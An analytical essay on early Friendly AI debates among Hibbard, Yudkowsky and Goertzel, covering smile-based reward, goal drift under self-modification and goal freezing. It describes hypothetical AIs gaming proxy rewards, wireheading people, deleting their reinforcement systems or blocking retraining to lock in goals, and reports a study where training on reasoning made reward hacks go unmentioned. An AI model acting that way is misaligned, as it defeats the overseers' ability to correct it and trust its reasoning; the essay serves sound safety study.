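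An AI might make mannequins because it mistook them for people, and Hibbard was right that more intelligence should prevent this mistake. But an AI might also make mannequins knowing what they are, because its recognizer rewards them, just as people buy artificial sweetener knowing that it isn't sugar. More intelligence wouldn't prevent this, since the AI is pursuing whatever its recognizer counts as a smile, genuine or not.

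The example of the baby has the same problem. Babies grow up to love their mothers rather than dolls in large part because of evolution. In the 2002 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that humans developed altruistic motives under specific selection pressures, as social beings who argued about one another's motives, and that an AI would not acquire these motives from reinforcement alone. Hibbard asserted that simple values would grow in "any truly intelligent AI" as they do in a baby, but he gave no argument.

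Hibbard made a stronger point when he said that Yudkowsky's argument would defeat any grounded definition of values, meaning one stated in terms of what a machine can observe. He thought this was why SIAI had left its own supergoal undefined. Under CFAI's external reference, the AI would treat a smile only as evidence about its goal, so it would gain nothing by manufacturing smiles. That works only if someone can specify what a smile is evidence of, and Yudkowsky had admitted that this part of CFAI was incomplete.

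### The 2004 revision

In the 2004 paper, Hibbard dropped the idea of a finished recognizer because he thought the world would change too much for it, especially once intelligent machines were in use. He instead proposed two sets of learning processes that run continuously. The first set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as measured by the first set's current recognizer. Hibbard compared this to the way people keep learning to read each other's expressions.

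The revision answers part of the mannequin objection. If an early AI shows people a mannequin and asks whether it is a happy human, they will say no, and the recognizer will learn from a case missing from its first examples, whereas a fixed recognizer would keep the error. Retraining also allows for changes in people. Hibbard thought they might one day take other physical forms and still want the AI to recognize them as human.

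To stop an AI from gaining by killing unhappy people, Hibbard also suggested in the paper that it go on counting the dead as maximally unhappy. In the example above, suppose each of the 10 billion dead counts 100 times as much as a smile. The penalty is then 10^12, which is negligible beside the mannequins' 5 × 10^18 smiles, so the safeguard matters only if the recognizer has already rejected the mannequins.

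### The smiley-face exchange

In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. He intended the chapter to replace CFAI as the standard introduction to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether the kind of AI Hibbard proposed would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard objected on 5 June that any superintelligence would be better at recognition than a human, and that Yudkowsky should be criticizing the 2004 version. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

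Yudkowsky answered that the outcome was stupid only in comparison with what the programmers had wanted. He wrote that an AI does not look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 proposals. He had chosen the older passage because the book's editors wanted him to name people and he wanted a citation from a peer-reviewed journal, although the text of Hibbard's piece describes it as a column.

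On 7 June, Hibbard repudiated his 2001 statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, though he was not sure that hard-wiring would inevitably fail. He asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning had to end in a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He also asked for a fairer test case, in which the AI recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how to do so.

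Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness. He explained that telling two things apart requires only information about those things, while sorting them into wanted and unwanted requires information about what somebody wants. A superintelligence could easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a human smile and still count both as happiness. He objected to the 2004 revision by imagining tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the AI would count as human agreement.

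Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of categories, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn the same ones. He told Yudkowsky that nearly everyone agrees on what a human is, and that a smiley would not count as one. He did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he considered a design that was "more likely" to be friendly the best available.

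That is a good answer as long as real people judge the smileys and speakers before the AI starts making them. But the revision is partly circular, because the recognizer learns from whoever it currently recognizes as human. If it classifies the speakers as human, they join the group that trains it, and quintillions of speakers would outvote 10 billion people. The revision also gives the AI a reason to pressure real people into using the word "happiness" for something easy to produce. Hibbard's test case avoids these problems by assuming that recognition stays accurate, which Yudkowsky doubted.

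Another participant, Robin Lee Powell, returned to the problem of drugged happiness. He said the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Weighting the long term heavily does not prevent this, because the pleasure never wears off. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize someone in that state as having "long-term life satisfaction", and that the AI would share their judgement. Powell said he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. By this point his idea of happiness had expanded to include much of what people want. That made it a safer goal than the one in the 2001 column, but much harder for a recognizer to learn than a smile.

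Yudkowsky was just as critical of his own early work, telling Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in CFAI. He could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, though he thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held. He kept the 2001 quotation in his chapter and added a note directing readers to Hibbard's response.

### "Magical Categories"

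In his blog post *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky expanded the argument with a story he admitted might not be true. In the story, Army researchers collected 100 photos of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest, and trained a neural network on half of them. It sorted the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

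The labels in the story fit both "tank" and "cloudy day", and Yudkowsky argued that far more than two concepts always fit. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept classifies each image as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A thousand labelled images determine a thousand of these classifications, and the rest depend on how the AI generalizes. If its examples were smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a concept that includes molecular smileys fits the labels as well as one that excludes them.

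This count proves little by itself, because people face the same enormous number of concepts and mostly learn the same ones, as Hibbard had pointed out. Yudkowsky's argument also depended on his claim that the boundaries of a concept like happiness depend on human values, including some that people notice only when a new case comes up. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so pictures of living and dead people from that time could not teach an AI whether switching off Schiavo's life support was murder.

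Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had given an AI a perfect concept of a human smile. Once powerful enough, he argued, the AI would wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies. Under the 2004 revision, it would mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that an AI should not maximize happy faces, because that goal was "too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". But he thought intelligence required the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but would not do so by mistaking smiling faces for happy people.

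Yudkowsky replied that the smile of someone with a badly burned face is unusual too, and that noticing this does not settle whether it counts. He also argued that if a superintelligence distinguishes faces from happiness, a design that uses faces as the reward has a problem, because the AI will go on pursuing faces. Legg had already conceded this. Legg's objection rules out a superintelligence that merely confuses the two, and it gives some support to Hibbard's claim that an AI could learn what people mean by happiness, but it does not explain how to make the AI pursue what it has learned.

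Hibbard returned to the question with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). They agreed that any machine able to destroy humanity would be able to learn human values, but Muehlhauser objected that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard accepted that reinforcement learning has problems when the reward is a signal sent to the AI from its environment, and said that other ways of defining the AI's goals could avoid them. His 2001 proposal, which used recognized smiles as a reward, relied on this kind of signal.

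Recent AI models provide some evidence on this. Models trained by reinforcement sometimes earn their reward through shortcuts their developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so Google attributed the drop to training directly on the reasoning.

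The model had often discussed its hacks openly, so it was probably not confused about what it was doing. This supports Yudkowsky's view that understanding what people want is different from being rewarded for it. The result is also a problem for the 2004 revision, because it shows that training on an outward sign of good behaviour can change the sign without improving the behaviour. However, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That offers some encouragement for Hibbard's approach, which aimed to make friendliness more likely without expecting proof. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he expected Hibbard's architecture, which he called "invariably fatal", to appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people.

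## Goertzel's objection: would Friendliness survive self-modification?

Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about which goal to give an AI, but both expected an AI with the right goal to protect that goal. Ben Goertzel, whose praise appears at the front of CFAI, thought an AI that rewrote itself many times might lose its Friendliness without choosing to.

### Why an AI would stay Friendly

In CFAI, Yudkowsky asked why a self-modifying AI wouldn't simply change its goals. His answer can be set out in three steps:

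1. The AI judges every action by how much Friendliness it expects to result, and changing its own code is an action like any other.
2. Its later actions will come from its goal system, so adding unFriendly content to that system would probably lead to unFriendly actions.
3. The AI therefore finds such a change undesirable and doesn't make it.

Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI change its goals, but wanted it to recognize bad changes as bad. He argued that a self-modifying AI would eventually discard any feature it could not justify by its own goals, and restore any feature it would have invented anyway. For example, if someone replaced the AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deleted its memory of the original, it would eventually notice and find a fast one again. He expected the same of Friendliness, so he thought an AI with a sound core could "tolerate and correct any number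 of surface errors".

All this assumes that the AI can tell whether a change will make it less Friendly. Goertzel doubted that it always could.

### Errors that compound

In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) sent SL4 a draft passage on Friendly AI from a book about Novamente, the AI system he was building. Novamente had no strict hierarchy of goals, but he thought he could approximate Yudkowsky's by keeping a goal called MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and encouraging the system to link its other goals to it. He was less confident that this arrangement would last.

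Goertzel thought that an AI modifying itself with the aim of staying Friendly would almost inevitably make a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then plan its next revision with impaired judgement, which would make further mistakes harder to notice. He asked how likely these errors were to build up.

Whether Friendliness would survive self-modification depends on how the error rate changes. The figures below are only illustrative, with accuracy about Friendliness represented as a single number that starts at 100%.

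| Assumed loss of accuracy | Left after 100 revisions | Left after 1,000 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per revision | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% per revision, with nine errors in ten repaired | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, halving with each revision | 98% | 98% |

Repairing most of the errors only delays the decline. The decline stops only if the error rate keeps falling fast enough as the AI improves. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky was relying on something like this, since Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification to be largely free of such errors. Goertzel's own intuition about this was "not so clear".

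The sorting algorithm is a poor comparison because the AI can time two algorithms to see which is faster. It has no independent test of its judgement about Friendliness, and if that judgement is damaged, the AI may use it to check itself and find nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky had considered a related danger in CFAI when discussing Friendly AIs that reproduce with mutations. He proposed screening each mutation with a tenth of the available computing capacity, then again with all of it. If the first screen ever missed something the second caught, the AIs should abandon the process as unsafe. He also suggested keeping copies of the original AI, with its original goals, to watch for problems. With these precautions in place, he considered a gradual build-up of undetected failures "unlikely verging on the absurd".

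The two screens would not catch the error Goertzel described, because both would use the same mistaken idea of Friendliness. The original copies are a better safeguard, since they don't inherit later errors. But they would have to understand successors much more intelligent than themselves.

### Concepts that shift

Goertzel also considered giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very hard, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others. The part of Novamente that represents Friendliness could look the same after a revision and still mean something different. He doubted that even a superhuman Novamente could keep the full meaning constant. It might eventually discover a way, but perhaps only after its idea of Friendliness had moved away from its programmers'.

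This is a serious problem for an AI with a fixed definition of Friendliness. It is less serious for CFAI, where external reference lets the AI revise its description of Friendliness as it learns more about what the description refers to. A person can learn that whales aren't fish and still be thinking about the same animals. But the AI also needs stable concepts of who its programmers are and why their statements count as evidence. If those concepts shift, it may no longer recognize a correction.

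In early May 2002, Goertzel made a more general argument in an SL4 message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on 3 May. Goertzel said that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard, and that people's intuitions about it are usually wrong. His example was weather, where informal arguments about stability were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected the real study of goal systems to begin only when there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on.

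Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI is an intelligent being that makes choices. He argued that anyone who saw a self-improving mind as "randomly drifting" would overlook the forces that made it more than that, and so could not build one. He was right that a system that corrects itself need not drift randomly. But Goertzel's argument from March requires only that the AI make errors it fails to recognize, whether or not they are random, and being able to choose doesn't help with those.

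Goertzel's point about intuition applies to him too. In an essay that month, he wrote that nobody could calculate how likely self-modification was to go wrong in Yudkowsky's design, then gave his own intuitive estimate as "extremely high".

### The dual network

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) objected to the structure of Yudkowsky's goal system. He had long argued that minds are organized as a "dual network", a hierarchy combined with a web of looser associations. More abstract concepts sit higher in the hierarchy, and the parts of the mind that handle them largely control the parts that handle more concrete ones.

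Goertzel applied this model to values. For most people, valuing human life is a basic value, and "Thou shalt not kill" is a rule derived from it. An AI's basic value might instead be life in general, and valuing human life could then be a derived rule, with about the same standing as people's concern for cows. Yudkowsky had put Friendliness to humans, a fairly concrete value, above more general ones. Goertzel expected self-modification to push any mind towards the dual-network form, so he thought starting with the opposite arrangement was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval". He acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis.

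Goertzel also thought that Friendliness to humans would be an unnatural value for a radically nonhuman mind. He saw no obvious reason for an AI to value humans if it were as far above them as they are above sheep or bacteria, and could create beings of human intelligence with hardly any effort.

In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May that Goertzel had confused how general concepts are with which events lead to which. He said goals tend to concern "basic-level" categories, the most general ones that people can still picture. "Chair" is typical, since it is easier to picture than "furniture" and more general than "kitchen chair". He thought that much of Friendliness was already at this level or could come to be for the AI, and that even a highly abstract supergoal could be stable if the AI had concrete examples and some feedback, which might just be a programmer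 pressing a yes or no button.

Yudkowsky's distinction between subgoals and subcategories answers most of the objection. A person buys an umbrella to stay dry, but an umbrella isn't a kind of dryness. In CFAI, a subgoal is below Friendliness because it leads to Friendliness, however abstract the subgoal is. Goertzel may have confused the two relations because Novamente recorded one goal as a subgoal of another with an "inheritance" link, which normally connects a category to its members. To defend the objection, he would have to show that abstract concepts take control of a mind even when its goals are arranged by cause and effect.

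The reply does not deal with compounding errors or shifting concepts, which can affect a goal at any level of abstraction.

### What Goertzel proposed instead

Goertzel wanted to build the most abstract values into the AI and teach it the rest. He divided the values he cared about into "Easy" and "Hard" ones. The Easy values included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of them, and preserving those that had been useful. A programmer could define these mathematically. The Hard values included life and happiness, which a young AI would not yet have concepts for.

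Novamente had a component called a PleasureNode, which it tried to keep satisfied. Programmers would wire it to respond to the Easy values from the start. Teachers could directly increase the AI's pleasure when it was near living things or happy people, so that it learned to value them. The system could not yet recognize either, and Goertzel had put off the work on perception for at least a couple of years. He considered wiring the Hard values into a mature AI, but its concept of human happiness would be spread over many parts of the system and difficult to find. He also thought later self-modifications would probably undo the connection.

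In the March message, he had also suggested keeping the AI among Friendly people. People who frequently interact tend to keep the same definitions of things, and he hoped an AI living in a human community would too.

Goertzel himself ranked the values that matter most for human safety among the less stable ones. He expected the Easy values to last best, the Hard values to have "at least a prayer of survival", and narrower rules such as being good to humans to be the most likely to drift. An AI could keep valuing new and diverse patterns forever without valuing people. Teaching an AI through a pleasure signal is also open to Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that the AI may pursue whatever produces the signal.

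Human company is the more promising part of the proposal because people can notice errors that the AI can't. It serves much the same purpose as the programmers' corrections in CFAI. Both work only if the AI changes slowly enough for people to keep up and continues to care what they mean.

### The opposite problem: goals that freeze

In December 2002, Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's AI would have the reverse problem. He imagined a "flat" reinforcement learner, much simpler than a human or a Friendly AI but able to model the world and invent new plans. Its reinforcement system changes its goals in response to events, while its current goals determine which actions look desirable.

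Suppose rewards have taught such an AI to want tidy rooms, and further rewards might teach it to want quiet ones. Once it can edit its own code, it can predict that keeping the reinforcement system may lead to fewer tidy rooms. It therefore deletes the system, and its goals never change again. Yudkowsky said this seems wrong to people because they treat moral arguments as evidence about something outside themselves. He wanted external reference to give an AI the same attitude.

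Hibbard first replied that Yudkowsky must be assuming a learner that could not work out the long-term effects of its actions. Yudkowsky said he had already assumed that it could, and that this made no difference. The next day, Hibbard accepted that his AI would refuse changes that harmed its values, and said he wanted this. The AI would be "locked into serving human happiness", but its more specific goals could still change along with what made people happy. He doubted that it would delete its reinforcement system, since any mind that can't predict the world perfectly needs to keep learning.

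They were partly describing different kinds of AI. If an AI chooses actions by the human happiness it expects, learning better ways to produce happiness serves its goal, so it has no reason to stop learning. If it instead follows whatever goals past rewards have given it, Yudkowsky's conclusion follows. Even in the first case, locking in the AI's goal is good only if its measure of happiness is right by then. Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which people keep retraining the AI's recognizer, is vulnerable to this problem because an AI that judges the future by its present recognizer has a reason to prevent the retraining.

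Hibbard said Goertzel had raised "exactly the opposite objection", that values might drift. He conceded that nobody could prove they wouldn't, but suggested asking any sane mother whether she would alter her brain to stop loving her children. The example supports his claim that an AI would refuse a deliberate change to its values, but it doesn't answer Goertzel's worry about unintended changes.

Drift and freezing can therefore threaten the same AI. Its goals may drift while it is too limited to foresee the effects of its revisions, and it may then lock in the errors once it becomes able to protect its goals. Freezing can also make later drift worse. An AI might guard the stored description of its goal and delete the system that let people correct it, while changes in its other concepts alter what the description means.

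CFAI has some protection against both, because an AI that regards its supergoal as uncertain has a reason to keep listening to people, and their corrections can undo some of the drift. The protection fails if the AI drifts so far that it stops treating what people say as evidence.

### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel kept working on the problem, which *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) called "goal drift", meaning that an AI ends up with different goals through the unintended effects of revising its code. He thought some desirable goals might plausibly survive, but did not settle how severe the problem was. Nick Tarleton, a reader, objected to adding a separate goal of preserving the AI's goals. He argued that if the AI had to trade this goal off against helpfulness, it would spend resources defending its goals and be less helpful. Yudkowsky had a similar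 reason for making Friendliness the only supergoal.

By 2012, Goertzel's recommendations were closer to CFAI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it impossible to guarantee Friendliness in artificial general intelligence (AGI), but proposed ways to make it more likely. One was a stable hierarchy of goals, with subgoals derived from a few top goals, which would not have to govern everything the AI did. They wanted to embed the top goals in a network of related concepts. In 2002, Goertzel had seen such a network as a source of drift. He and Pitt still expected it to shape what the goals meant, but now also thought it could protect them, because the surrounding concepts might preserve much of a goal's influence if the AI removed the goal. They also wanted early self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved.

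Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed giving an AI "metagoals", which are goals about how its other goals should change. Some would keep its goals stable, and others would let them change at a moderate pace. He based the first kind on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns one version of a system into the next, and d the distance between two versions. The theorem requires a number c below 1 such that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) for every pair of versions x and y. If c is 0.5, each revision at least halves the distance between any two versions. Repeated revision then leads to a single version that F leaves unchanged.

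Goertzel applied this theorem to probability distributions over an AI's possible states, but only sketched the proofs. If the conditions hold, each revision would shrink differences instead of enlarging them, which would answer his old worry about compounding errors. But a stable AI would not necessarily stay Friendly. Under the theorem, every starting point leads to the same end point, so a Friendly start is not enough, and the revision process itself has to favour Friendliness. Goertzel wrote that the general problem was "not going to be fully solvable".

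Goertzel has nevertheless become more confident about very intelligent systems. In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that he had convinced himself mathematically that a beneficial superintelligence could, with high probability, keep its goals while modifying itself. It might be able to simulate a change's effects before making it. He had no comparable proof for an AI of roughly human intelligence, which would be much worse at modelling itself. This brings him closer to the view he attributed to Yudkowsky in 2002, that a capable enough AI would make few errors of this kind. On this view, the danger remains in the early revisions, before the error rate has fallen.

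Goertzel said Yudkowsky's institute had run into a similar difficulty, because its neat theory for nearly unlimited computing power revealed little about practical systems. Yudkowsky had not treated CFAI's argument as final either. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes him as seeking a decision theory for agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code".

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel argued that people will start an AI with some version of human values and teach it through useful work, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. He thought this made a good outcome more likely but did not guarantee it. His argument gives a reason to expect a better starting point than a random mind would have, but he had argued in 2002 that a good starting point might not last.

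He now has some experimental systems of the kind he wanted in 2002. In the interview with Shapira, he described OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misinterprets what a user wants or disables itself with a bad modification, so his team had it test changes on a clone first. These failures show that a self-modifying system can damage itself by accident, but they do not test goal drift, because OmegaClaw did not have a sophisticated goal system at the time. Testing on a clone also easily catches a change that stops the agent from working, but it might miss one that makes the agent slightly worse at judging what is good for people.
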